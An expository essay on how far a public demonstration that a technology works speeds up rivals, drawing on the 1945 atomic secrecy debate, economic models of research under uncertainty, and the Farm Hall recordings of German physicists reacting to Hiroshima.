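# Existence proofs in technology races: how far knowing that something works speeds up imitators

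## What a demonstration tells a rival

In debates about technology races, an existence proof is a demonstration that convinces others a technology is possible, whether or not it shows how anyone did it. The phrase comes from mathematics, where a proof can establish that an object exists without producing one. The atomic explosion over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, were both existence proofs. Each showed doubters that the technology could work, but not how to build it.

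Writers on technology races often claim that a demonstration gives away the leader's most valuable secret, which is that the technology works. Rivals no longer have to worry about spending years and fortunes on something impossible, so they should catch up sooner. Whether this claim is true matters to anyone considering testing a weapon in the open or announcing a laboratory result.

The strong form of the claim holds that the only real secret is that the thing can be done. Any competent rival with enough money will follow soon after learning this, so guarding blueprints achieves little, and a leader who wants to stay ahead has to hide the achievement itself. The weak form holds only that a demonstration saves rivals some time. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form, partly because it would be true whether the saving were three weeks or fifteen years. The strong form is easier to prove wrong,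 because it implies that a rival who learns only that a machine works should do nearly as well as one who has also stolen the drawings.

### The atomic debate of 1945 and 1946

The maxim took shape in arguments over the atomic bomb. In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, a branch of the Manhattan Project, wrote a secret report for the American government on what the bomb would mean after the war. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, expected secrecy to protect the United States for a few years at most. They argued that the fundamental facts of nuclear power were common knowledge among physicists. British scientists knew nearly everything the Americans did, apart from some engineering processes. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps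 despite every effort to conceal them. In peacetime the project's staff would scatter to universities and go on working on related problems. Cornering the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had large reserves of its own.

The same scientists nevertheless thought a demonstration would matter a great deal. Without an international agreement, they wrote, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, or eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. Franck and colleagues preferred to reveal the bomb on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and use the occasion to press for international control. If control looked unlikely,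 they advised against even this demonstration. They thought the United States needed another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, and that until then it would do better to let other countries enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

The Franck Report also described the risks of delaying a demonstration of the atomic bomb. Word might leak out and start the race anyway, other nations might distrust the United States because of the secrecy, and the American public might not pay for further work without a demonstration. It is unclear how far the Truman administration discussed any of this, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). On 21 June 1945 the Interim Committee, senior officials handling atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning.

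The warning about guesswork is an early form of the modern claim, and it already has the difficulty that a demonstration gives rivals both information and a motive. Franck and colleagues estimated that Soviet scientists would need "a few years" if the Americans concealed everything they could, and that other nations would need three or four years after a public demonstration. These figures are loose, and the concealment in question concerned scientific results more than the bomb's existence. Still, the delay that the scientists hoped to gain is hard to see when the two estimates are compared.

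The strong form of the argument appeared in a draft that circulated in February 1946. In his chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the armed services considered it axiomatic that keeping a device secret means keeping its existence secret. "The essential basis of secrecy of the atomic bomb", he concluded, therefore "disappeared on August 6, 1945". He was answering General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who had told a public meeting late in 1945 that the bomb was a problem for the generation after next. Groves granted that the Soviet Union might have first-rate scientists, but he thought it lacked the engineering talent and industrial laboratories that would decide how long the job took.

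Brodie expected other powers to be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The Americans had taken three and a half years without knowing that a bomb was possible, and he thought it snobbish to suppose that another great nation would need twenty or thirty once it knew. He also argued that a country with fewer engineers could assign all its relevant talent to the bomb, as Japan had done before the war with its excellent torpedo. It could also read the Smyth Report, the official account of the project, which the American government published within days of Hiroshima. The report described in general terms the five processes for making the explosive material that the Americans had pursued at once in case some failed. A reader could pick the most promising, probably the plutonium process, and reach comparable output for less than half the cost.

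That last saving is large and has little to do with the news from Hiroshima. The explosion proved that a bomb could work but did not show which of five routes a newcomer should take.

Other people at the time had different views of what the secret was. The historian of science Steven Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, his review of a history of American nuclear secrecy, recounts that President Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Two months later, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should guard their practical production methods. Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nearly all knowledge about producing atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone acquired it. Shapin himself comes close to the strong form when he says that the biggest secret was that the bomb was possible, and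 that Hiroshima revealed it. But he adds that others could build one if they met two very large conditions, knowing what the Americans knew and spending what the Americans had spent.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed much the same idea in December 2024, when he wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works, and extremely hard to do something new, risky and difficult when you don't know whether it will work. He was praising researchers who take that kind of risk, not setting out a theory of imitation. But his post links knowing that something works with copying it, and the two need not go together. The knowledge removes a doubt, but a rival still needs something to copy.

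### Four things that arrive together

A rival can learn up to four things from a demonstration, but people who repeat the maxim tend not to distinguish them. Suppose a baker has never managed to make a flaky gluten-free croissant.

Suppose a baker is trying to make croissants, and a friend tells her that a shop across town sells them. She now has only feasibility information, the knowledge that a goal can be reached. If the friend adds that the shop freezes its butter and rests the dough for two nights, she also has method information, the knowledge of which route reaches the goal and how to follow it. Buying a dozen and cutting them open gives her access, meaning that she has the product, its outputs, its documents or its makers to learn from. Hiring the shop's pastry cook would give her much more access. If she sees the queue outside the shop and spends her savings on a second oven, that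 is mobilization, the money, people and priority that a rival commits because of a demonstration. If she is selling croissants by the spring, she will have trouble saying which of these led to her success.

The atomic case had all four. Hiroshima supplied feasibility information. The Smyth Report supplied method information, and Shapin writes that Soviet scientists avidly read a quick Russian translation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the Manhattan Project who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow extensive design details. Groves had feared mobilization throughout the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that Groves suppressed news of the project, censoring newspapers that even alluded to its secret factories, because word of it might push scientists elsewhere to speed up their own efforts. In this he was more worried that they would work harder than that they would learn something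 from the news.

Shapin borrows Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that, which covers facts, theories and drawings, and knowing-how, the practical skill of making and operating things, much of which nobody writes down. Ryle held that you cannot derive knowing-how from knowing-that. Learning that a technology works adds a single fact to a rival's knowing-that. The practical skill exists in people and working factories, so the rival still has to hire it, steal it or develop it at home. Some Americans argued after the war that neither kind of knowledge was the real obstacle, and that controlling the ore would do more than guarding ideas. On that view, a country could learn everything it wanted to know from a demonstration and still lack the material for a bomb.

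In artificial intelligence the four things can arrive within days of each other. When a company announces a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, and publishes its test scores, rivals learn that those scores are achievable, and investors may decide the same day to fund a rival's attempt to match them. If the company also sells the model to the public, rivals can question it freely and train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, anyone can download. By January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a model, R1, that performed on par with OpenAI's o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). But given these other ways to learn from a rival, the match alone is weak evidence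 of how much it helps merely to know that o1 worked.

### Why a short catch-up time proves so little

Defenders of the maxim usually point to how quickly a rival followed. This catch-up time, measured from the leader's achievement to the rival's equivalent one, is easy to look up, but it doesn't show how much time the demonstration saved. Suppose a rival matches the leader after two years. If it would otherwise have taken twenty-seven months, the demonstration saved it three months. If it would have taken twelve years, the demonstration saved it ten years. Calculating the saving requires the counterfactual catch-up time, which is how long the rival would have taken had the demonstration stayed unknown, and there is no way to look that up.

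Rivals are probably close already, because teams tend to attempt a thing when the science and materials for it have just become available, usually to several teams at once. Nuclear fission was public knowledge before the Second World War, and physicists in several countries saw what it might lead to. Two groups starting from the same discovery will often finish near each other even if neither hears of the other's success. The cases people remember and retell are also the close finishes, where the follower was most likely to have been nearly there already.

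Catch-up time can also understate the effect of a demonstration. Many Allied and German scientists believed that nobody could turn fission into a weapon, or that the attempt would take too many resources from a country at war. A government that listened to them might never have started. If such a government built a bomb ten years after Hiroshima, its catch-up time would look long, even though the demonstration was nearly the whole reason it built one.

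Estimates of catch-up time also depend on which dates are used. A rival does not always learn of an achievement on the same day as the public. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam, two weeks before Hiroshima, that the United States had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, and Shapin thinks he probably knew already through Fuchs. Writers can also report very different catch-up times for the same race depending on whether they count to the rival's first crude success or to parity. Franck and colleagues allowed other nations three or four years to overcome the head start and eight or ten to draw level, because the leader would keep advancing.

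Each source of evidence avoids some of these problems, but none avoids all of them. Formal models of research start from stated assumptions about how doubtful a goal was, and derive how much a rival's effort and speed should change once the doubt is gone. They can show when the effect should be large or small, but not whether any real race fits the assumptions. The nearest thing to an experiment is a group of people who learn that a device works and little else. German physicists whom the British were holding in England were in roughly that position when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, and their captors were recording their conversations.

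Historical cases offer more detail but are harder to interpret. The Soviet bomb project began before Hiroshima and became a crash programme after it, so its records can show what changed, although espionage and the Smyth Report make it harder to isolate the effect of the news itself. Comparing it with the telescope, the aeroplane, Sputnik and the Moon landing helps to show whether news of a success does more for imitators when the method is easy to guess. Rushes to replicate a scientific result are useful because many laboratories try at once over a short period, and because the result sometimes turns out to be wrong. Those cases show how people respond to an apparent demonstration when there is no working method to find.

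Surveys of companies can give typical figures for the cost and time of imitation relative to the original innovation. But the imitators in these surveys usually have the product to examine, so knowing that it works can account for only part of any saving reported. Records of AI models have exact dates and many followers, but most followers could also read published papers and query a rival's model. The most informative AI episodes are likely to be those in which a leader withheld its method or cut off access while the announcement stayed public.

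## Formal models of research when nobody knows whether the goal is possible

Economists have studied research that may prove impossible since the early 1990s, mainly to explain why firms start projects, abandon them or keep quiet about them. In the simplest model, one firm has one project and can find out whether it is feasible only by trying. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends this model to a race between two companies. The single-firm model is enough to show where an existence proof can save a rival time.

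### Why a firm gives up on something possible

Let p be the firm's estimate of the probability that the project is feasible. If it is feasible, success comes at random with a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year of succeeding given no success so far. Research costs c a year and success is worth V. The firm expects to earn p × h × V a year by continuing, so continuing makes sense only while p is above c/(hV).

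Each month without success lowers p, because a feasible project might have succeeded by then and an impossible one could not have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. The calculation is simplest in odds, p/(1 − p). After t years without success, the firm multiplies its starting odds by e^(−ht), the chance that a feasible project would have produced nothing by then.

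Suppose that p starts at 0.5, h is 0.5 a year, V is $100 million and c is $20 million a year. The firm at first expects to gain $25 million a year by spending $20 million, so it goes ahead. It will stop when p reaches 20/(0.5 × 100), or 0.4. The odds fall from 1 to two-thirds by that point, which takes about 0.81 years, or a little under ten months.

If the project is feasible, it takes two years on average, so a firm that quits after ten months has only a one in three chance of succeeding. Allowing for the possibility that the project is infeasible, the firm succeeds one time in six, and one time in three it abandons a project that would have worked. Quitting in those cases is not an error, because given what the firm knew, another month of research would have cost more than it was likely to bring in.

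### What news of success changes

Suppose that a rival announces success a few months after the firm has quit, and the firm believes it. Awaya and Krishna do not let a firm rejoin the race once it has left, but that rule is easy to drop here. The firm's p jumps to 1, but its h stays the same because the announcement didn't explain how the rival succeeded. If the firm goes back to work, it will need two years on average, as long as it would still need if it had never stopped.

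In this model, an existence proof shortens catch-up time only for rivals that would otherwise have given up or never started. The size of the effect depends on how much they doubted that the goal was possible. The table keeps the same prize, cost and hazard rate and changes only the firm's starting belief.

| Starting belief that the project is feasible | When the firm quits if it hears no news | Chance of succeeding before then, if the project is feasible |
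|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never starts | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 years | 33% |
| 0.7 | 2.5 years | 71% |
| 0.9 | 5.2 years | 93% |

A firm that initially sees a 0.3 probability that the goal is possible would never begin work on its own, so any success it has is due entirely to the announcement. A firm that starts at 0.9 is willing to work for more than five years without a result, and the announcement saves it almost no time. The quick followers that defenders of the maxim cite probably belong near the bottom of the table.

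The same parameters help separate the four things a demonstration can bring. Feasibility information raises p, method information raises h, and access raises h and may also lower c. Mobilization usually means that success has become worth more to the rival, which raises V. If the firm in the example learned enough about the method to double h, its average wait would drop from two years to one, and it would keep going until p fell to 0.2. Raising p, even to 1, would not shorten that average wait.

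That last result depends on the assumption that the firm can only work or not work. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) lets firms choose how much to spend. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their research budgets and may leave the race. Doubt can therefore slow a firm that doesn't quit, and news that removes the doubt should restore some of its spending. The news then speeds up even a rival that would have persisted without it, but it does so by raising the rival's budget, which an outsider would see as mobilization.

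### When a rival's success is discouraging

So far the example has assumed that the firm can still earn 100 after its rival succeeds. Usually it would earn less, because the rival now has the patent or the customers. Suppose the firm would earn W by coming second. It now knows that the project is feasible, and resumes work only if 0.5 × W is more than 20, which means W must be above 40. If W is 50, the firm expects to spend 40 over two years to earn 50, so it resumes work. If W is 30, it stays out, even though it knows the project is feasible. Under a strict patent, W may be close to zero.

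A rival's success shows that the project is feasible, but it also means that a firm still working on it can no longer finish first. Before the announcement, the firm expected to earn p × h × V a year, where p is the probability it gave to the project being feasible, h is its yearly chance of success if so, and V is the value of finishing first. Afterwards it expects h × W, where W is the value of finishing second, so its incentive to work grows only if W is greater than p × V. A firm that thought the project 45% likely to be feasible needs second place to be worth more than 45% of first place, and one that was 90% sure needs more than 90%. The same announcement can therefore encourage a rival that had doubts and discourage one that was confident. Weapons are a special case, since a government may want one more once its enemy has it, and W could then exceed V.

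Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, come closest to modelling a pure existence proof. In their model, a technology leader can announce that it has applied for a patent, which tells a follower that the new technology exists but not how it works. The follower then raises its estimate of its own chances of success, by a lot if the two firms' research is closely related and hardly at all if it is not. A correlation between 0 and 1 measures how closely related the research is.

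The follower also learns that it can no longer get ahead. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's illustrative example, developing the technology is worth 2 to a follower if the leader lacks it, but only 0.375 if the leader has it, because the follower then only saves on licence fees. These values imply that the announcement deters the follower from research when the correlation is below about 0.64 and prompts it to start only when the correlation is above about 0.78. Between the two figures, the follower stays out whether or not it hears the news. A leader has a reason to say nothing if the news would encourage its follower, though the effect of the news on current sales can outweigh that reason.

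Angenendt and Ganglmair then looked for this pattern in 1,797 press releases in which American companies announced pending patents between 2015 and 2021. Announcements were less common in industries where companies' products were more alike, as the model predicts if similar products mean similar research. The press releases show which companies chose to announce pending patents, but not how competitors responded, so they are evidence about leaders' expectations more than about followers' speed.

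A rival's breakthrough can also change what a firm works on. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms can develop a product with an old technology or look for a new one that would make development faster. Suppose that the old technology takes four years on average, finding the new one takes two, and using it takes one more. Both firms will look for the new technology until one of them finds it. If the other firm can see this, it stops searching and returns to the old technology, hoping to get lucky and finish before its rival. Kim and Poggi choose their assumptions so that quitting altogether is never worthwhile. The firms also never doubt that the new technology can be found, so a breakthrough has no doubt to remove and only discourages the rival.

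### Four routes, one of which works

Much research is a search among possible routes, in which each failure rules one out. A constant hazard rate doesn't capture this, because it assumes that the chance of success stays the same however long the search has gone on. Suppose there are four possible routes to a goal, exactly one of them works, and testing a route takes a year. Testing the right one achieves the goal. Someone who knows that one route works, but not which, will succeed after one, two, three or four years with equal probability, for an average of 2.5 years.

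A searcher who doubts that any of the routes works, but tries them all anyway, also takes 2.5 years on average if one does. News that one works therefore doesn't shorten the search, but it can stop the searcher from giving up. Suppose the prize is 100, the search costs 20 a year, and there is an even chance that any route works. Searching until one works or all have failed would then cost 65 on average for an expected prize of 50, so the searcher would not start. Someone who knows that a working route exists expects to spend 50 to win 100, and so starts. A searcher who was already more than about 62% sure would have started anyway, so the news saves no time.

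Knowing which route works cuts the search to one year. Ruling out two of the four routes cuts it to 1.5 years, and real demonstrations often contain hints that do this. A photograph of the machine or the name of a supplier may be enough. Brodie expected readers of the Smyth Report to save time in this way.

Failure does not discourage the searcher in this example, because each failure leaves fewer places for the answer to be. If the odds start even, the chance that any of the four routes works falls from a half to a fifth after three failures, but the chance that the next one works rises from an eighth to a fifth. A searcher who thinks the search worth starting will therefore keep going until a route works or all of them have failed. Real researchers rarely have a complete list of routes, which is one reason they do stop halfway. Awaya and Krishna mention a model by Chatterjee and Evans that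 lies between the two pictures. It has two paths, and firms may switch from one to the other as their beliefs change.

### Races with an unknown success rate

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, introduced the idea that a rival's success is partly good news. In the model, firms race through more than one stage without knowing how hard the early work is. When one firm completes it, the other falls behind and is less likely to win. But the success may also be a sign that the project is easier than it looked. Choi sums up this second effect, which earlier models had left out, as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger, so Choi describes the trailing firm as ambivalent.

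A rival's quick success is much better news for a firm than a slow one, as an example with made-up rates shows. Suppose the early stage is either easy, with a success rate of 1 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.1, and both are equally likely at first. A firm then expects the stage to take 5.5 years. If its rival succeeds almost immediately, the probability that the stage is easy rises to 91%, and the expected wait drops to about 1.8 years. If the rival succeeds only after three years, during which both firms have been failing, the probability that the stage is easy is still only about 4%, and the expected wait is more than nine and a half years.

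The drop from 5.5 years to 1.8 is a change in the firm's forecast. The stage was just as easy before the rival completed it, and a firm that kept working without knowing of the rival's success would have finished just as soon. Choi's effect can make a firm stay in the race or invest more, but it should not count as time saved for a firm that would have stayed anyway.

Choi also suggests that the effect may explain innovation shelving, where a firm puts a finished invention aside instead of using it. Presumably, a firm may prefer to hide its success if rivals would learn from it that the work is easy. But firms in Choi's race model cannot hide a success, and much of the later research examines what happens when they can.

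### What happens when firms can hide their success

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, extend Choi's two-stage race by letting firms choose whether to disclose a first-stage success. Two firms must first make an invention, which may be impossible, and then turn it into a product, which is certainly possible. A firm that makes the invention can disclose it and collect a prize, but its rival can then start on the product too. The firm can instead keep the invention secret and work on the product alone, at the risk that the rival makes the same invention in the meantime and ends up with half the prize. Neither firm can see whether the other has quit.

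The race has only one symmetric equilibrium, where both firms follow the same strategy and neither could do better by changing its own. A firm that makes the invention early discloses it, because its rival still has plenty of time and might well succeed too. A firm that makes it later keeps quiet and waits for its rival to quit, because the rival is close to giving up and disclosure would encourage it to continue. Past a certain date, a firm without the invention quits. News of the invention can therefore help a rival only if the invention comes early.

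Firms start concealing earlier when research is more expensive. In one of Song and Zhao's examples, the invention is 80% likely to be possible and, if it is, each firm makes it at a rate of 1 per year. With expensive research, firms disclose for about the first five weeks, conceal for the next ten, and then quit. These figures imply that when at least one firm makes the invention, its rival learns of it through disclosure only about 42% of the time. When Song and Zhao cut the cost of research to a quarter, firms still conceal for ten weeks, but only after disclosing for about sixteen months, and they disclose about 98% of inventions. The ability to hide a success therefore matters much more when firms are close to abandoning a race than when they are keen to run it.

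Secrecy can also discourage research before anyone announces the invention. In the case where research is expensive, a firm that has not made the invention worries increasingly that its rival already has, which would halve the prize. Both firms quit so early that together they have about a 36% chance of making the invention, compared with 40% for a single firm with no competitor. When research is cheap, the two firms together persist slightly longer than the single firm would.

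Song and Zhao say that in Choi's model one firm's early success always benefits the opponent, and that this follows from the assumption that nobody can hide a success. Choi's own summary, however, allows for the opponent to be worse off overall. Song and Zhao's model is also difficult to apply to existence proofs, because disclosure in it hands over the solution itself. The rival learns that the goal is feasible, learns the method and gains access all at once. Their result therefore explains when a leader will want to conceal an invention, but not how much the bare news of one is worth.

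### Silence and departures as evidence

If firms announce successes promptly, silence is informative too. In Awaya and Krishna's model, when two firms work on the same problem and each can see that the other has not succeeded, their confidence falls twice as fast. With the numbers from the first example, both would quit after about five months instead of ten. In Song and Zhao's model, firms lose confidence more slowly when their rivals might be hiding a success, because silence no longer implies failure. Rivals of a secretive leader therefore have some reason to keep hoping even when the leader has found nothing.

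Rivals can also learn from departures. In Awaya and Krishna's full model, an established company has better private information about feasibility than a startup does, and each can see when the other quits. If the established company has bad information, it never enters the race. The startup sees this but may carry on alone if its own information is good enough, and sometimes it wins, so the less-informed firm wins at least as often as the better-informed one. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2003) studies a similar race in which each firm has a private hint about feasibility and can see only whether the other is still taking part. Awaya and Krishna cite a real example from Moscarini and Squintani's later work, in which firms in the United States and Britain gave up after a Japanese consortium abandoned its project to build fifth-generation computers.

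### When both the research and the action are private

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models a race in which rivals learn nothing from each other about whether a technology will work. Two companies investigate a technology, such as self-driving cars, and each decides when to stop investigating and either launch or drop out. Neither can see what the other has found or whether it has launched. Each knows only that it has a competitor and that launching first is more profitable.

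A company without a competitor would investigate until it was confident enough to act. With a competitor, it may stop at a random moment and launch with less information. If both companies start out fairly optimistic, they may immediately launch or drop out without investigating. This can happen even when investigating costs nothing, because the time it takes gives the other company a chance to get in first. Competition makes both companies hurry even though neither has shown the other anything. A rival that speeds up after a public demonstration may be reacting partly to the same pressure, which a well-founded rumour could also have created.

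Bai's conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the launch itself is secret, which fits the months before a demonstration better than the months after. The second is that a quiet stretch of research makes a company more confident, as it might if serious flaws tend to show up early. In the quitting model, a quiet stretch always makes a company less confident. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, another model in which firms' progress is secret, strengthening patent rights does not necessarily make firms disclose more.

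### How much the models can settle

Most of these models assume that if one firm can reach the goal, any firm can, so a rival's success shows the others that they could succeed too. Awaya and Krishna note an exception, a model by Wong in which the feasibility of each firm's project is independent of the others, so firms learn nothing from one another's failures. Most real cases are in between. A laboratory that hears of a success elsewhere may learn that something is physically possible but still not know whether it can do it with its own people and equipment, at a cost it can bear.

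The models also assume that firms calculate correctly. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) describes an experiment in which people searched for hidden treasures in groups or alone. In one version, the rules protected players' discoveries so thoroughly that, in theory, the only effect of being in a group was that players could see what the others did. Players in groups searched slightly more for new treasures, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that seeing a rival succeed encourages people to explore more intensively, though this direct test gives that conclusion little support.

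## What physicists worked out once they knew the atomic bomb worked

When the Americans bombed Hiroshima, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. Most of the ten had spent the war on uranium research. They now had no laboratory, budget or government to work for, so the news could not lead them to start a crash programme. They heard it on a known evening, and the microphones recorded their reactions. It is hard to find a closer approximation to an experiment on existence proofs.

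The models of research predict that news of success matters most to people who have given up, and the German physicists recorded at Farm Hall had largely given up on a bomb. According to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, they told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources at hand. They then concentrated on a reactor, which they called an engine and never got to work.

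### The evening of 6 August

Shortly before dinner the officer in charge, Major Rittner, told Otto Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn, whose chemistry experiments had led to the discovery of nuclear fission (the splitting of the uranium atom), felt responsible for the deaths the bomb had caused. Rittner calmed him with alcohol, and Hahn went down to tell the others.

*A Bomb Dropped on Hiroshima... and a Sunny Bank Holiday* (2013), a blog post, copies the script of the short six o'clock bulletin from a book by David Irving, who is not reliable enough to be the only source. According to the script, the Allies had produced "the atomic bomb" and dropped one on a Japanese army base, with the power of 2,000 of the RAF's ten-ton bombs. The script does not include the word "uranium", which fits what the physicists said at dinner. Werner Heisenberg, the most influential physicist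 in the German project, asked whether anyone had heard the word. Nobody had, and he concluded that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms.

Werner Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government, or that the bomb was a new chemical explosive. His younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker noticed that the claimed power matched what splitting uranium should release, but still doubted that the bomb used uranium. Otto Hahn, who had thought a uranium bomb was twenty years away, told the others that they were second-raters if the Americans had one, then said he would bet on a bluff.

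An existence proof helps only people who believe it, and for three hours some of the best-informed physicists in the world did not believe that the atomic bomb worked. Their expertise made the news harder to believe. Heisenberg remarked that an invention should surprise only people who have had nothing to do with it, and that their surprise was a bit odd after five years' work. Weizsäcker came close to the modern argument that knowing something works helps imitators. He said that if the bomb was easy to make and the Allies knew it, the Allies must also expect the Germans, if they kept working on it, to find out how before long.

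At nine o'clock the physicists all listened to the official announcement, and Rittner reported that they were stunned to realise the news was genuine. Within minutes they were arguing about how the Americans had done it.

### What the broadcasts gave away

By then they knew much more than that a bomb was possible. Truman (1945) had announced an explosive power of more than 20,000 tons of TNT and said that bombs were already in production. In a newspaper text of the announcement in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, he described "two great plants", many smaller works and a peak workforce of 125,000, many of whom had been working for thirty months. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) disclosed that by the summer of 1941 a British scientific committee had found a reasonable chance of producing a bomb during the war.

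Such details mattered because the physicists already knew that the main difficulty was separating uranium's isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. Only uranium-235, about 0.7% of the natural metal, would serve as an explosive, and nobody in Germany had managed to separate much of it. The men used the news at once, with mixed results.

| What the internees heard or read | What they concluded |
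|---|---|
| The project cost about £500 million | Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible if the Allies had spent it all on separating isotopes |
| It employed well over 100,000 people | Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, guessed at a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, machines that sort atoms by weight |
| The Allies would build engines "in future" | Hahn inferred that they had made an explosive before they had a reactor |
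| The Allies could not yet control the energy | Weizsäcker inferred that German reactor work would still be valuable |

Harteck was on the right track. *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy's commentary on the transcripts, confirms that the Manhattan Project made its first highly enriched uranium this way. But the physicists' conclusions about reactors were badly wrong. The Americans got a reactor working in December 1942 and had been making plutonium, another bomb material, in reactors since December 1944. On 7 August Heisenberg was still saying that if the Americans were behind on the "engine", meaning the reactor, there might be money in it.

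The men at Farm Hall learned that a bomb was possible and a little about how it had been made, some of it misleading. The size of the workforce was probably the most useful clue, since it showed that the Americans had succeeded by working on a large scale. The fact that an aircraft had carried the bomb also put a limit on how much uranium it could contain.

The German physicists had also had clues during the war. That evening Hahn recalled that British and American journals had published nothing on fission since January 1940. He had noticed this during the war, but it had not led to a German crash programme.

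### From 54 centimetres to 6.2

Late in the evening, Hahn asked Heisenberg in private how the bomb worked. The answer depended partly on how much uranium-235 it needed. Neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, escape from the surface of any lump of uranium, and if the lump is too small, so many escape that the chain reaction dies out. The critical radius is the radius of the smallest sphere in which the reaction keeps going. Heisenberg instead estimated how far the neutrons would wander during the explosion and got a radius of about 54 centimetres. He put the weight at about a ton, but Bernstein and Cassidy redid his calculation and got thirteen tons.

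On 14 August, eight days after the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg lectured to the other internees on the same subject. In the intervening week he had had some newspapers and the company of nine colleagues. He used a different method this time and calculated a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres. A sphere of that size contains about 1/660 as much uranium as the one he had described to Hahn.

Heisenberg told Hahn that he had "never worked it out", meaning how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed that anyone could get the pure isotope. There was no point in calculating the amount if nobody could separate it, and separation looked even more hopeless to anyone who supposed that a bomb took tons.

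In Britain, the calculation came before the bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated the critical mass in 1940 and got about 600 grams. Jeremy Bernstein, annotating the transcripts for The New York Review of Books in 1992, gives the true figure as 58 kilograms, nearly a hundred times larger. But the low estimate made a bomb look feasible, roughly as Hiroshima did for Heisenberg five years later, and it persuaded first the British and then the Americans to try.

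### What Heisenberg had known before

How much we can conclude from the eight days depends on what Heisenberg already understood on 5 August. Historians have argued about this for decades, mostly because they want to know whether he tried to give Hitler a bomb.

Paul Lawrence Rose argued in a 1998 book that Heisenberg made the 54-centimetre error by 1940, never corrected it, and so believed throughout the war that a bomb would take tons of uranium-235. The physicist Amand Lucas adopts this view in Europhysics News (2007), and suggests that Heisenberg's colleagues accepted the figure because of his prestige and neglected the bomb work. Bernstein and Cassidy come close to Rose's view. They find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the proper calculation before the lecture, and they call it absurd to think that he understood more than he told Hahn.

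If Rose is right, Farm Hall is about the best evidence for the strong form of the claim. On his account, Heisenberg had been wrong for five years and got the answer nearly right eight days after learning that the bomb worked. But the five years don't measure the time saved, because Heisenberg had not spent them working on the question. A sceptical colleague who pressed him in 1940 might have got the same result in a week. Hahn did press him at dinner on 6 August 1945, asking why he used to say that 50 kilograms would do and now wanted two tons.

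Hahn's question also counts against Rose's account, since it suggests that Heisenberg had once had a much smaller number in mind. Meyer and Schwarz (2015) build on it in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, which re-examines the report on uranium that Heisenberg wrote for the German army in the winter of 1939–40. The report deals almost entirely with reactors and mentions explosives on only two pages, but they show that a reader could have deduced the critical radius from its reactor equations. They also argue that Rose misread a key ratio in those equations when he claimed to find the error there.

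Meyer and Schwarz also cite an estimate of between 10 and 100 kilograms in an anonymous 1942 report to the army, which they think must have come from Heisenberg. Bernstein thinks somebody else in the badly coordinated project made the estimate and Heisenberg never knew of it. Meyer and Schwarz read the 54 centimetres as a simplified picture for Hahn, a chemist who wanted to know roughly how the bomb exploded. They argue that Heisenberg could not have meant the figure seriously, because it plainly contradicted the fact that the Americans had just dropped a bomb from an aircraft.

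That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Heisenberg had made an arithmetic mistake. Done correctly, his calculation gives thirteen tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, but he thought the answer was about one ton, which a bomber could carry easily. The argument also does not explain why he had talked of tons at dinner, when he was not teaching anyone. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that he suspected hidden microphones and was concealing what the Germans knew so that they could bargain with it. In July, however, he had laughed at the idea that the British would use microphones. Meyer and Schwarz concede that this seems to contradict their explanation, and that there is no hard evidence he had ever extended his reactor theory to a bomb.

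If they are right, Heisenberg learned very little physics from the news of Hiroshima. He had been able to do the calculation for more than five years, and he did it once he had a reason to. An existence proof would then save a competent rival about a week on this part of the work, provided the rival intended to do it anyway.

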